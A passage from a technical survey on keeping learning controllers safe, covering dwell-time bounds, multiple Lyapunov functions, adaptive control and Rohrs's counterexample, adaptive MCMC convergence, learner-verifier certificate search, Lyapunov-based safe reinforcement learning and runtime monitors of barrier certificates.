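An agent can also be safe if it keeps each policy for long enough. The number of steps that a policy stays in force is its *dwell time*. In the example, each step multiplies the current policy's potential by at most 0.8. At a switch, the new policy's potential is at most 5 times the old one's, since neither V₁ nor V₂ ever exceeds 5 times the other. If every policy stays in force for n steps, the potential therefore changes from one switch to the next by a factor of at most

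5 × 0.8ⁿ.

This is 1.05 for n = 7 and 0.84 for n = 8, so 8 steps between switches guarantee that the state converges to zero. In general, with a decay factor λ per step and a comparison factor μ at each switch, the dwell time must exceed ln μ/ln(1/λ).

In fact, 2 steps are enough, because two steps under the same policy bring any state to zero. The rule requires 8 only because of the choice of potentials. With the potentials x₁² + 17x₂² and 17x₁² + x₂², the comparison factor worsens to 17, but the decay factor improves to 4/17. Since 17 × (4/17)² = 16/17, the same rule now allows a switch every 2 steps. *Linear Programming based Lower Bounds on Average Dwell-Time via Multiple Lyapunov Functions* (2023) uses linear programming to compute dwell-time bounds for linear systems.

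Even at a switching rate that permits convergence, a noisy system can remain far from its target. Suppose noise raises the bound on the expected next potential from 0.8V to 0.8V + c. Under a single policy, the long-run mean of V is then at most c/0.2 = 5c. If the system switches between the policies for V₁ and V₂ exactly every 8 steps, the same calculation gives a bound of 129c on the mean just after a switch.

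A strict minimum dwell time is awkward if the agent occasionally needs to change policy twice in quick succession. Hespanha and Morse relaxed the rule in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* (1999). They allow the number of switches in any interval of length T to be as large as

N₀ + T/τ,

where τ is the *average dwell time* and N₀, the chatter bound, is an allowance for bursts. After T steps, the potential is at most μ^(N₀ + T/τ)·λ^T times its starting value. It still converges if τ exceeds ln μ/ln(1/λ), whatever N₀ is. But the burst can multiply the bound by μ^N₀ before the decay catches up. With μ = 5 and N₀ = 10, this is a factor of nearly ten million, so a system can converge and still pass through unsafe states on the way.

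A dwell time that guarantees stability as a strict minimum may not guarantee it as an average. Della Rossa and Tanwani (2024) give a counterexample in *Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*. An average allows a burst of quick switches followed by a long stay, and the long stay may not undo all the damage from the burst. The rule based on λ and μ is safe for both kinds of dwell time because it already applies the full factor μ at every switch.

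Hespanha and Morse apply their result to a controller that never stops learning. A supervisor program has m candidate controllers, each designed for a different model of the machine. It scores every model by its recent squared prediction errors, with older errors fading at a rate 2λ (here λ is a forgetting rate). The supervisor changes controller only when another model's score is better by a factor of at least 1 + h. This margin ensures an average dwell time of at least

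ln(1 + h)/(2λm).

With five candidates, λ = 0.01 and h = 1, that is about 7 time units. If λ is small enough relative to ln(1 + h), all signals stay bounded under any bounded noise. Earlier proofs for this kind of supervisor relied on showing that switching eventually stops, which persistent noise usually prevents. Hespanha and Morse assume, for simplicity, that one of the candidate models matches the machine exactly.

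Some policies in a sequence may even be unstable, as long as the agent doesn't use them too often. In the cooling example without noise, the good policy multiplies x² by 0.81 at each step and the bad one multiplies it by 1.1025. The room's temperature therefore approaches the target in the long run if the bad policy is used for less than about 68 per cent of steps. Liu and colleagues treat the general case, which limits both the number of switches and the time spent in unstable policies. They prove that a precise form of this stability holds if and only if a suitable family of potentials exists. But a limit on the long-run share of bad steps does not by itself prevent an unsafe state, because 15 bad steps in a row take the room from 5 degrees off target to more than 10.

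### Multiple Lyapunov functions

A monitor can compare each policy's potential with its own earlier values instead of bounding the jump at every switch in advance. *Stability of Switched and Hybrid Systems* (Branicky, 1993) introduced *multiple Lyapunov functions* for this purpose, and *Multiple Lyapunov functions and other analysis tools for switched and hybrid systems* (Branicky, 1998) developed the method further. The method assumes that there are finitely many policies and that each potential V_i never rises while policy i is in force. If, whenever the agent returns to policy i, V_i is no higher than when the agent last left that policy, the equilibrium is stable, though the system need not converge to it.

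V_i can rise by any amount while another policy is in force, as long as it has come back down by the time policy i returns. In the table above, the agent leaves policy 2 with V₂ = 4 and returns to it with V₂ = 80, so the condition fails at the first return.

For a system without noise, a monitor can check this condition by storing one number per policy. The check is useless for an agent that never returns to an old policy. If every gradient step produces new parameters, no policy has an earlier value to compare with, so the condition holds automatically even if the state grows. Branicky's proof also relies on the number of policies being finite, because it builds nested regions with one layer per policy. For continual learning, the potential has to cover the learning process as well.

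### Learning as part of the state

When the extended state includes the learned parameters, a change of policy is just another movement of the state. Adaptive control, the branch of engineering concerned with controllers that adjust their own parameters, has used potentials over the extended state for decades. The simplest case is a machine with one state variable,

dx/dt = ax + u,

where u is the control and a is an unknown constant. If a is positive, the machine is unstable without control. The controller keeps an estimate â of a and applies u = −(k + â)x, for some k > 0. Writing e = â − a for the parameter error, the closed loop is

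dx/dt = −kx − ex.

The potential adds the squared state to the squared parameter error:

V = ½x² + e²/(2γ),

where γ > 0 sets the speed of learning. Since a is constant, e changes at the same rate as â, and so

dV/dt = −kx² − ex² + (e/γ)·dâ/dt.

The sign of the middle term is unknown because e is unknown. But if the learning rule is dâ/dt = γx², the last term equals +ex² and cancels the middle term, leaving dV/dt = −kx². The potential never rises, so x and â remain bounded and x converges to zero, even though the controller doesn't use the value of a.

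With a = 2, k = 1 and γ = 1, starting from x = 1 and â = 0, the initial policy drives the state away from zero, since it gives dx/dt = x. The state grows to √2 as â rises, then falls to zero. V falls throughout, from 2.5 to about 0.09. The estimate â ends at 2.41, while the true value is 2. The controller has learned enough to stabilise the machine but not to identify it, and the proof does not depend on â converging to a.

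A runtime monitor cannot compute this V, because V contains the unknown a. It can compute ½x², but that term rises at first even though the system is working as planned. But the proof also implies that k times the integral of x² never exceeds the starting value of V. If the engineer knows that a lies between 0 and 3, the starting V is at most 0.5 + 4.5 = 5, so a monitor can add up x² over time and raise an alarm if the total passes 5. The total in this run is 2.41. With this learning rule, the estimate â rises by exactly γ times the same total, so the check amounts to an upper limit on â.

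### Rohrs's counterexample

The cancellation depends on the machine matching the model exactly. A small constant disturbance would keep x away from zero, and since dâ/dt = γx² is never negative, â would then rise forever. Within the model this does no harm, because a larger â only makes the controller correct errors more strongly. Real machines have delays and lags that the model leaves out, and with enough lag a very strong correction causes growing oscillations.

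By the end of the 1970s, researchers had proved stability for a family of adaptive controllers. In *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985) pointed out that all these proofs assumed exact knowledge of the machine's *relative degree*, which roughly measures how indirectly the control acts on the output. They tested a controller designed for a first-order machine, with transfer function 2/(s + 1), on one that also contained a fast, heavily damped lag, 229/(s² + 30s + 229).

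A short calculation shows the danger. With feedback gain K, the closed loop of the real machine has the characteristic polynomial

s³ + 31s² + 259s + 229 + 458K.

By the standard stability test, 31 × 259 must exceed 229 + 458K, so K must be below about 17. Without the lag, every positive gain would be stable. The controller began at a gain of 0.65, well inside the limit. The simulations gave these results:

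| Reference signal | Disturbance | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | none | unstable |
| 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8t | none | settles |
| 2.0 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | unstable |
| 2.0 | 0.5 sin 8t | output seems to settle, then unstable |
| 0 | 3.0, constant | output settles for a long time, then unstable |

The real machine begins to oscillate at a frequency of 16.1 when the gain reaches its limit. A designer can avoid commands at that frequency, but in the last two rows, a disturbance that is constant or at a harmless frequency also eventually destroys stability. The output looks almost steady while the feedback gain drifts, until the gain passes its limit. Rohrs and colleagues found that making the disturbance smaller only delays the failure. The time to instability is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance that remains at the output, so halving it makes the system last about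 four times as long.

A potential computed from the output alone would give little warning in these runs, because the danger builds up in a parameter, the learned gain. A monitor needs to read that gain as well, and needs a rough estimate of how large a gain the real machine can tolerate.

Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues concluded in an earlier version of the paper (1983) that the algorithms could not be used in practice because the physical system would eventually become unstable. In the 1985 version, they limited this conclusion to the algorithms as published and said that these need a known stable backup controller or some other "safety net". In a commentary printed with that version, Karl Johan Åström accepted that the instability occurs and explained why the parameters drift. With a constant reference signal, a line of parameter values fits the data equally well, and disturbances push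 the parameters along that line. A more varied signal reduces the line to a point. Åström therefore recommended switching off adaptation when the data are not informative enough, which he described as the common-sense rule of not fitting a model to bad data.

Another remedy is *projection*, which keeps a parameter within a chosen range. In the scalar example, if â stops rising at an upper limit of at least a, the term that no longer cancels is −ex² with e ≥ 0. This term can only make V fall faster, so the original proof still holds. *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues, 2013) proves that projection keeps all signals bounded for a class of scalar machines with unmodelled dynamics that includes Rohrs's example. *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control* (Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues) extends the approach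 to linear machines whose full state can be measured.

General guarantees remain weak. *Robust Online Control with Model Misspecification* (2021) notes that a general solution from 1988 tolerates only a negligible amount of model error when the parameters are very uncertain. *Partial-State DADS Control for Matched Unmodeled Dynamics* (2025) obtains strong guarantees for a special class of systems and leaves open how far they extend. *Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2026) proves stability for random nonlinear systems if the unmodelled part, relative to the size of the signals, stays below a threshold δ₀. According to the paper, a larger neural network model may leave less of the system unmodelled but can also lower δ₀.

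### Adaptive Monte Carlo

The same problem arises in *Markov chain Monte Carlo* (MCMC), a family of statistical methods that sample from a complicated probability distribution by running a random process whose distribution converges to it. Each step follows a rule called a *kernel*, which corresponds to a policy. Adaptive MCMC tunes its kernel as it runs. *Coupling and Ergodicity of Adaptive MCMC* (Roberts and Rosenthal, 2005) shows that the adaptive process can converge to the wrong distribution even when every fixed kernel converges to the right one.

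One of their examples has four positions in a row. Suppose the target distribution gives position 1 a probability of 1 per cent, position 2 one in a million, and positions 3 and 4 half of the remainder each. At each step, the algorithm proposes a random move of up to γ positions. It accepts the move with probability equal to the ratio of the new position's target probability to the old one's, or always if that ratio exceeds 1. It sets γ to 2 after an acceptance and to 1 after a rejection.

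In the long run, the algorithm spends 1 per cent of its time at position 1 if γ is fixed at either value, but about 95 per cent if γ adapts. The adaptive algorithm reaches position 1 from position 3 by jumping over position 2. A rejection then sets γ to 1, after which the algorithm can leave only through the very improbable position 2, so its chance of leaving is one in 20,000 per step.

Roberts and Rosenthal prove that two conditions together restore convergence:

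- *Diminishing adaptation*: the difference between successive kernels, measured at the state where it is largest, tends to zero in probability.
- *Containment*, as later papers call it: if the kernel were frozen now, the time it would need to converge from the present state stays bounded in probability.

The proof compares the adaptive process with one whose kernel is frozen. For a large enough N, the frozen kernel almost certainly needs at most N steps to get close to the target. Once adaptation is so slow that the kernel hardly changes over N steps, the adaptive process is nearly indistinguishable from the frozen one over the last N steps before any later time, so it is also close to the target at that time. The kernel can keep changing forever, and by an infinite total amount, provided the changes become small or rare.

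A further example, "Stairway to Heaven", shows why slowing the adaptation is not enough. The states form an infinite staircase, and there are two kernels with the same target distribution. Under each kernel, half the states lead upwards and half lead downwards. A process that is climbing under a fixed kernel eventually has a proposal rejected, lands on a downward state and descends. The adaptive rule switches kernels after that rejection, so the state now leads upwards. The process climbs forever with probability one. Rejections become rarer as it climbs, so the kernel changes less often and adaptation diminishes. However, containment fails because the time needed to come back down keeps growing.

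Each of the two kernels has its own potential with negative drift outside a finite set, but Roberts and Rosenthal note that the kernels have no potential in common. They also prove that a common potential guarantees containment if it falls by a fixed proportion outside a set C and every kernel partly loses its dependence on the starting point inside C. *The Containment Condition and AdapFail algorithms* (2013) shows that containment is sufficient but not necessary. For example, a process that alternates between a kernel that converges and one that never moves violates containment, because the second kernel never converges, but the process still converges to its target at half speed.

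### What the two conditions demand of a learning agent

Diminishing adaptation requires an agent's behaviour to change less and less, or less and less often. Continual learning at a constant rate violates this condition, as does retraining every month with equally large changes. The condition also conflicts with the need to keep up with a changing environment. Small parameter changes don't guarantee that it holds, because even a tiny update can change the behaviour of an agent that always picks its highest-rated action.

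Containment requires that the agent's current policy could always return the system to normal in a reasonable time from its current state. No monitor can observe this directly, because it concerns what would happen if learning stopped. *Ergodicity of an Adaptive MCMC Sampler under a Probability Bound* (2026) makes the conditions easier to verify for samplers by expressing them as distances between states and between parameters.

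The conclusion is also weaker for an agent than for a sampler. A sampler's kernels are all designed to have the same long-run distribution, but an agent's policies generally have different ones. The same proof therefore shows only that the agent's behaviour at a late time is close to the long-run behaviour of its recent policy. If the system would spend at most 5 per cent of its time outside C in the long run under each fixed policy, then the probability that the learning agent is outside C at a late time is at most slightly more than 5 per cent.

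This is a statement about many possible runs, and a single run can go differently. Roberts and Rosenthal construct a sampler that meets both conditions but occasionally returns to the faulty adaptive rule for a block of steps much longer than all earlier blocks combined. These blocks become rarer but never stop, and the average over the whole run is wrong again at the end of each one. A bounded common potential rules this out for the share of time spent outside C, because its bound on that share holds in almost every run.

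An agent can avoid both failures if it eventually stops learning. If every policy converges when held fixed, so does the final one. Learning from a separate copy of the system is less reliable. For samplers, it preserves the target distribution once the process has reached it, but does not guarantee that the process will reach it. In the two-policy example, a schedule that alternates regardless of the state keeps the system at zero if it starts there, and drives it away from (1, 0).

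A less drastic rule is to let the algorithm update its parameters only while the process is inside a fixed bounded set. Under this rule, *Adaptive schemes for piecewise deterministic Monte Carlo algorithms* (2020) lets every kernel have its own potential. Containment follows from diminishing adaptation and some further technical conditions. In the two-policy example, suppose the agent may change policy only when the state is within distance 1 of zero. From (1, 0), policy 2 takes the system to (0, 2), which is too far away for a switch, so policy 2 stays in force and the next step brings the system to zero.

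## Finding a potential and restricting policy updates to keep it valid

Lyapunov's theorem shows what a potential proves but gives no method for finding one. For a simple system, an engineer can guess a formula and check it by hand. For harder systems, a program searches among polynomials or neural networks, and a second program checks the result at every state. Each policy update can invalidate that check, so some learning algorithms accept an update only if a potential still decreases under the new policy.

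### Energy, value functions and polynomials

Energy is a good first guess for a mechanical system. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) also suggests the *value function* V, which gives the total future cost from each state under a policy. Reinforcement learning algorithms often estimate it already. If a step from state x to state x' costs r(x), which is positive away from the target, then V(x) = r(x) + V(x'), so V falls by exactly r(x). In the noise-free cooling example with a cost of x² per step, the value function is x²/0.19.

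This argument fails if the algorithm discounts future costs, as most do. Under the bad policy x' = 1.05x, with a discount factor of 0.8, the value function is x²/0.118. It is finite and positive, but it rises by about 10 per cent at every step. A discounted value function is therefore only a candidate potential until someone checks that it decreases at every step.

*Sum-of-squares optimisation* searches for a polynomial potential. The program looks for coefficients that make both the potential and its rate of decrease sums of squares. Since a sum of squares is never negative, one algebraic identity then proves the inequality at every state. An example comes from Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2025), in *BarrierBench*, a collection of 100 verification problems. The system is

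dx₁/dt = 4.5 − x₁, dx₂/dt = x₁ − x₂ − 3, dx₃/dt = −0.5x₃, dx₄/dt = −0.3x₄,

and the certificate is

B = (x₁ − 4.5)² + (x₂ − 1.5)² + x₃² + x₄² − 25.

Writing p = x₁ − 4.5 and q = x₂ − 1.5, the rate of change of B is

−(p² + q² + (p − q)² + x₃² + 0.6x₄²),

so B never rises. It is negative at every permitted starting state and positive at every unsafe one, so the system can never become unsafe. (Taheri and colleagues found this certificate with a language model, but the proof has the form that a sum-of-squares program looks for.)

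The search for coefficients is a convex problem, which standard software solves efficiently when the system is small. The computation required grows rapidly with the number of state variables. The method also requires polynomial dynamics, which excludes common systems such as a motor with a maximum torque.

### The learner-verifier loop

A neural network can represent many more shapes than a low-degree polynomial. To train one as a potential, the learner samples states and penalises the network wherever it violates a certificate condition. As Yu and colleagues point out, this guides training towards a correct certificate without guaranteeing one, because a network can satisfy the conditions at every sampled state and violate them in between. A verifier closes this gap in a loop:

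1. The learner fits a potential to the certificate conditions at a finite set of states.
2. The verifier searches the whole state space for a state that violates a condition.
3. If it finds one, the learner adds this counterexample to its data and fits the potential again.
4. If it proves that there is none, the loop ends with a certified potential.

Policy 1 from the earlier two-policy example maps (x₁, x₂) to (2x₂, 0). Suppose the learner can choose only the two positive coefficients in c₁x₁² + c₂x₂², and starts with both equal to 1. The verifier finds the counterexample (0, 1), where the potential rises from 1 to 4. The potential falls there only if c₂ exceeds 4c₁, so the learner changes the coefficients to 1 and 5. The potential now falls by x₁² + x₂² at every step, which is positive everywhere except at the target, so the verifier finds no more counterexamples and the loop ends.

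If the same potential must also work for policy 2, the state (1, 0) is a counterexample, since the potential rises there from 1 to 20. Removing it requires c₁ > 4c₂, which contradicts c₂ > 4c₁. The contradiction is easy to see in this small case, but with a neural network the loop may keep producing counterexamples, and the engineer cannot tell whether no potential exists or the network is too small to represent one.

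Many verifiers use an *SMT solver*, a program that tries to find values that satisfy a logical formula about real numbers or prove that there are none. The engineer gives it the negation of a certificate condition, so any values it finds are a counterexample to that condition. The solver may run out of time before it does either.

In Taheri and colleagues' version of the loop, the learner is a language model. It proposes a formula, a program tests the formula at 5,000 sampled states, and an SMT solver checks the formulas that survive. The model then receives any violated conditions and counterexamples. With Claude Sonnet 4, the loop solved 90 of the 100 problems, compared with 41 for a single prompt. With GPT-4o, it solved 46, compared with 17. Nobody has to trust the language model's reasoning, since the solver checks the result. But if the solver cannot handle a function, the verifier may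 replace that function with a Taylor approximation. The proof then covers only the approximation unless someone also bounds the error.

### Fitting a potential to the safe region

In *The Lyapunov Neural Network* (2018), Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause trained a potential V to certify as much as possible of a system's *region of attraction*, the set of states from which the system converges to its target under a fixed policy. If V falls at every state where V ≤ c, except the target, all those states belong to the region. If V is quadratic, the set where V ≤ c is always an ellipse or its higher-dimensional equivalent, which may fit the true region badly.

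Their potential V is the sum of the squares of a neural network's outputs. They restrict each layer's weights so that only a zero input gives a zero output. For example, the top block of each weight matrix has the form GᵀG + εI, which is always invertible. V is therefore zero at the target and positive everywhere else, whatever values training gives to G, so the verifier only needs to check that V falls.

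The algorithm first finds the largest c for which V falls throughout the set V ≤ c, which becomes the certified set. It then samples states from a slightly larger set and simulates the system forward from each one. States whose trajectories enter the certified set are safe, because the system converges from there. Training reshapes the potential to include these states and exclude the others, with a heavy penalty where V rises. The penalty does not guarantee that V falls, so the algorithm must verify the potential again after each update. The certified set may shrink between rounds, and it is not guaranteed to eventually fill the true safe region.

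Richards and colleagues tested this on a simulated upright pendulum with limited torque. The state consists of angle and speed, and the network has three layers of 64 units, or 8,320 weights. After 18 rounds of ten training steps each, the certified set covered most of the true region and was larger than the sets certified by a quadratic potential and by a sixth-degree polynomial from sum-of-squares optimisation. The polynomial did badly because the optimisation had to leave out the torque limit.

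### What a verifier needs and what verification costs

An SMT solver needs the exact equations of the closed loop, including the policy. For a stochastic system, the verifier also needs the noise distribution.

Richards and colleagues' grid method needs less information, namely the next state from each grid point and a *Lipschitz constant* L, which limits how much the change in V can vary between nearby states. If no state is further than τ from a grid point and V falls by more than Lτ at every grid point, then V falls everywhere.

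In the cooling example, the drift of the uncapped x²/100 is 0.0001 − 0.0019x². Within 10 degrees of the target, it changes by at most 0.038 per degree. At 1 degree off target the drift is −0.0018, so each grid point covers 0.0018/0.038, or about 0.047 degrees, on either side. About 200 points, spaced 0.09 degrees apart, therefore cover all temperatures between 1 and 10 degrees from the target. The check cannot succeed at the target, because V is zero there and cannot decrease. A grid can therefore prove that the system returns to a small target set, but not that it converges to a single point.

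For eight rooms, a grid with the same spacing needs at least 200⁸ points, or about 2.6 × 10¹⁸. At a million checks per second, this would take about 80,000 years. Using fewer points where V falls steeply greatly reduces the number of checks, but the number of points still tends to grow exponentially with the number of variables. SMT solvers don't need a grid. Taheri and colleagues consider problems with up to eight state variables, though they use polynomial certificates instead of neural networks. They note that safety verification is undecidable even for some systems with piecewise-constant dynamics, so no verifier can settle every case.

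These sizes are much smaller than the extended state of a learning agent. Even the small policy network that Berkenkamp and colleagues trained for a pendulum would add over 1,000 weights to that state. Most methods therefore leave the learning rule out of the verified system and restrict what the rule produces instead.

### Exploring inside a certified region

Perkins and Barto (2002) introduced Lyapunov functions into reinforcement learning, with potentials designed by hand. Later work tried to certify safety while the agent was still learning how its environment behaves. Berkenkamp, Moriconi and colleagues (2016), in *Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems with Gaussian Processes*, used experiments to enlarge the certified region of a fixed controller without leaving its true region of attraction. The 2017 paper lets the policy change as well. It assumes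 a system without random disturbances and requires:

- Lipschitz constants for the dynamics and the policy;
- a statistical model whose error bars contain the true dynamics at every state, throughout learning, with probability at least 1 − δ;
- a potential V;
- an initial policy that is safe in some small region.

The algorithm uses the model to compute the highest value V could plausibly take after each action in each state. It then looks for a policy and the largest c for which V falls, even in this worst case, from every state where V ≤ c. Inside this region, among the actions that will keep V at or below c, it tries the one whose effect is most uncertain under the model. Updating the model with the result narrows its error bars, which usually allows the algorithm to certify a larger region.

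Suppose the certified region in the cooling example is everything within 5 degrees of the target, where V ≤ 0.25. The room is 4 degrees off target, and the model predicts that a new action would leave it 4.5 ± 0.3 degrees off. The worst case is 4.8 degrees, where V is 0.23, so the agent may try the action. If the prediction were 4.5 ± 0.8, V could reach 0.28 and the algorithm would forbid the action. The permitted action raises V from 0.16 to at most 0.23, but the room stays in a region from which the certified policy can bring it back to the target. A monitor that checks that V falls at every step must therefore make an exception for exploration.

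Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every region the algorithm certifies lies within the true region of attraction and no experiment takes the system outside it. If a policy update would shrink the certified region, the agent can keep the previous policy.

They tested a simplified version on a simulated pendulum, starting from a model that underestimated its mass and ignored friction. After 50 measurements, the certified region and the performance of the neural network policy had improved substantially, and the pendulum had never fallen. However, the error bars in this test were narrower than the proof requires, because they gave high confidence at each state separately but not at all states at once.

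### Turning a cost limit into a limit on each update

*A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2018) defines safety as keeping the expected total safety cost of an episode at or below a limit d₀. Each episode starts from a state x₀, and each state x has a safety cost d(x) ≥ 0, for instance 1 if the agent is on an obstacle and 0 otherwise. A common alternative is to add a weighted penalty for safety costs to the agent's objective and adjust the weight during training, but the policies used during training can exceed the limit.

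Let π_B be the current policy, with expected total cost D_B ≤ d₀ and expected episode length T_B. Spread over the episode, its unused budget per step is

s = (d₀ − D_B)/T_B.

Let L(x) be the expected total of d + s from state x to the end of the episode under π_B. Then L is zero at the end, and L(x₀) = D_B + s·T_B = d₀. For each action a, let

Q(x, a) = d(x) + s + E[L(x') | x, a].

The new policy π must satisfy, at every state x,

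Σₐ (π(a|x) − π_B(a|x))·Q(x, a) ≤ s.

Suppose the limit is 5 obstacle hits in 100 steps, and the current policy averages 2. Then s is (5 − 2)/100 = 0.03. If Q is 0.3 higher for a shortcut than for the current action, the update can move at most 10 per cent of the probability to the shortcut, since 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03.

To see why the new policy stays within budget, note that the average of Q(x, a) under π_B is L(x). Substituting this and cancelling s turns the constraint into

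d(x) + E_π[L(x')] ≤ L(x),

where E_π is the expectation under the new policy. The drift of L is therefore at most −d(x). Adding this up over an episode, the expected total cost is at most L(x₀) minus the final value of L, which is d₀ − 0. The new policy is therefore within the limit.

The constraint always has a solution, because keeping π_B makes its left side zero. Among the policies that satisfy it, the algorithm chooses the one that looks best for the task. That policy becomes the new π_B, and the algorithm recomputes s and L. By induction, if the first policy is within the limit, so is every later one.

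The proof assumes one policy and one L for the whole episode. If the agent changed its policy halfway through, the new L might be higher at the current state, like the rise from 4 to 20 in the two-policy example, and the total could exceed d₀. An agent that runs without episodes has no natural point at which to update its policy under this proof.

Chow and colleagues tested the method on a grid of 625 squares, where 5 per cent of moves went in a random direction. Given the transition probabilities, the policy-iteration version always stayed within the limit and performed well. Other methods that guaranteed safety barely improved on the cautious starting policy, and the penalty method began to exceed the limit as the number of obstacles grew. The exact method must solve a small linear program for every state at each update, which is practical for 625 states but not for a robot that takes camera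 images as input.

### What function approximation does to the proof

For larger problems, neural networks estimate L and Q, and another network imitates the policy selected under the constraint. The inequality then holds only approximately. If the left side of d(x) + E_π[L(x')] ≤ L(x) exceeds the right by up to η at each step, the bound on the total cost of a T-step episode grows from d₀ to d₀ + ηT. With a limit of d₀ = 5 and T = 200, an error of 0.025 per step doubles the bound to 10.

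The induction also breaks once a policy exceeds the limit, because its unused budget s is then negative and keeping that policy no longer satisfies the constraint. Chow and colleagues claim continued safety for the neural network versions only if the approximation errors are low. In the grid tests, these versions started from random policies, so the induction lacked its first step. Once they found a safe policy, later policies remained safe in those runs, but the theorem did not guarantee this.

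*Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2019) extended the method to continuous actions, such as steering angles. One version replaces the constraint at every state with a single constraint on the average over sampled states, so an update can satisfy the average constraint while violating the original one at some states.

The other version corrects actions one at a time. Let a₀ be the action that the policy proposes, a_B the previous policy's action, and g the gradient of Q with respect to the action at a_B. If g·(a₀ − a_B) exceeds s, the algorithm replaces a₀ with

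a₀ − λg, where λ = (g·(a₀ − a_B) − s)/(g·g).

The paper prints a plus sign instead of the minus, which would worsen the constraint violation. The correction is the smallest that satisfies the constraint if Q is linear in the action, so it becomes less reliable as a₀ moves away from a_B.

In simulated locomotion tasks, both versions quickly brought the safety cost below the limit. In a simulated robot navigation task, every method, including these two, ended training above the limit. Chow and colleagues attribute this to approximation error and randomness, and add that the limit was too strict. They then ran a trained policy on a real robot, which travelled 500 metres in an office and avoided people and obstacles. Yu and colleagues note that such algorithms perform well but provide no way to check whether a learned policy is correct.

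### Certificates that adapt during operation

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance*, update the certificate while the system runs. The dynamics contain an unknown parameter, such as the friction of a road, and the controller keeps revising its estimate. Let V be the probability, according to the current estimate, that a fixed reference controller would become unsafe within the next T steps. This is a bounded potential between 0 and 1. With time measured in steps, the simplest form of their condition requires each action to satisfy

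E[V'] ≤ (1 − κ)V + κρ,

where ρ is the acceptable risk and κ is a constant between 0 and 1. V' uses the next estimate of the parameter, so the inequality already includes the expected effect of revising it. If V is below ρ at the start, its average stays at or below ρ, because (1 − κ)ρ + κρ = ρ.

This removes the need to verify a new certificate each time the estimate changes, but the controller must compute a probability of failure at every step. The theorem assumes that some action always satisfies the condition, and V is only as accurate as the statistical model behind it. V also describes the reference controller, so replacing that controller changes V. The risk applies to each window of T steps and can accumulate over a long run. Wang and colleagues tested the method on simulated lane keeping with 12 state variables, more than any BarrierBench problem has, but estimating a probability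 at the states a car visits is much easier than proving an inequality at every state.

### One potential or a new one for each policy

A common potential can make policy updates easy to check. In the cooling example, a program can force every action into the range for which x²/100 is already a valid potential, from 0.1 to 1.9 times the gap per step, and the agent can learn within that range. For a more complicated system, the engineer must prove that every state has at least one action that lowers V enough, and the program needs a model accurate enough to identify such actions.

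The restriction also excludes some safe policies. A controller that removes a twentieth of the gap at each step cools the room reliably, but at 1 degree off target its drift is only −0.000875, not −0.0018. The engineer can allow it by choosing a smaller ε, which raises the bound on the long-run share of time outside the target set from 5.3 to 10.3 per cent. A policy that saves energy by leaving the room alone overnight has no negative drift, so no ε would allow it.

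If the engineer finds a new potential for each policy, the agent may use any policy the engineer can certify, but each update requires another search and another proof. Verification time then limits how often the policy can change, in addition to the minimum dwell time. If a proof takes an hour, the agent can change its certified policy at most once an hour.

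## Testing the drift condition while the agent runs

A verifier may need hours to check a potential at every state, and for a large system it may never finish. A runtime monitor needs little more than one subtraction per step. In a random system, however, the monitor has to combine evidence from many steps and correct for the higher chance of a false alarm that comes with repeated checking.

### Checking a system without noise

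Yu and colleagues call their monitor for violations that have already happened the Certificate Policy Monitor, or CertPM. It reads the system's states and the times at which they occurred. It also needs the barrier function B and the sets of starting and unsafe states, but not the equations of motion. In their sign convention, B is high where the system is safe, and it must satisfy three conditions:

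- B is at least 0 at every starting state;
- B is negative at every unsafe state;
- wherever B is at least 0, dB/dt + B ≥ 0.

The last condition lets B fall, but at a rate no greater than its current value, so B can approach zero without crossing it. CertPM estimates the rate from two successive readings as

(B(x_{n+1}) − B(x_n))/(t_{n+1} − t_n).

For a barrier function B, the monitor raises an alarm if the state is unsafe, if B is negative, or if the sum of B and its estimated rate of change is negative. For a Lyapunov function V, the monitor checks that V is zero at the goal and nonnegative elsewhere, and that its estimated rate of change is negative outside the goal.

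Suppose the bad policy controls the room from the cooling example in continuous time without noise, so that dx/dt = 0.05x, and let B = 1 − x²/100. Then dB/dt is −0.001x², and the third condition fails once the room is more than 9.53 degrees off target. From a start at 5 degrees, CertPM raises its first alarm after about 12.9 time units, and the room becomes unsafe after 13.9. A stricter certificate would have given an earlier warning. If the engineer had used x²/100 as a Lyapunov function, which should never rise, CertPM would have raised an alarm after the first two readings.

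The estimated rate differs from the true one by at most

½Δt·(C_B·L_f + C_f·L_B)·C_f,

where Δt is the time between readings. This follows from Taylor's theorem if C_B and L_B bound the first and second derivatives of B, C_f bounds the system's speed, and L_f limits how quickly that speed varies between nearby states. For the room with Δt = 0.1, the error is at most 0.0005. CertPM compares its estimate with zero and makes no allowance for this error, so it can raise a false alarm when the true value is only just above zero. An engineer could add the allowance, but would need values for C_f and L_f, which are hard to obtain for a system whose equations nobody knows.

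A second monitor, PredPM, estimates how much time is left before the system could become unsafe, before B could become negative, and before the third condition could fail. For each of these, it looks for the acceleration, within a physical limit, that would bring about the violation soonest. Suppose a drone is 20 metres from an obstacle and approaches it at 5 metres per second. At constant speed it would arrive in 4 seconds, but if it can accelerate at 2 metres per second squared, it could arrive in 2.6. PredPM warns if the time is below a threshold that the user sets. (The formula printed in the paper has the comparison the wrong way round, and would warn only when the danger is far away.)

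PredPM therefore assumes the worst possible controls, and may warn about a collision that the actual policy would easily avoid. But it can also overestimate the time left, because it searches for the fastest route by gradient descent and may not find it.

Yu and colleagues tested both monitors on a simulated delivery drone that flies among 1,024 others. Before repair, the drone was outside the unsafe set 94 per cent of the time, but its learned barrier function met the third condition only 45 per cent of the time. So most of the violations CertPM can find in such a system are faults in the certificate rather than collisions.

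### Why one rise proves nothing in a random system

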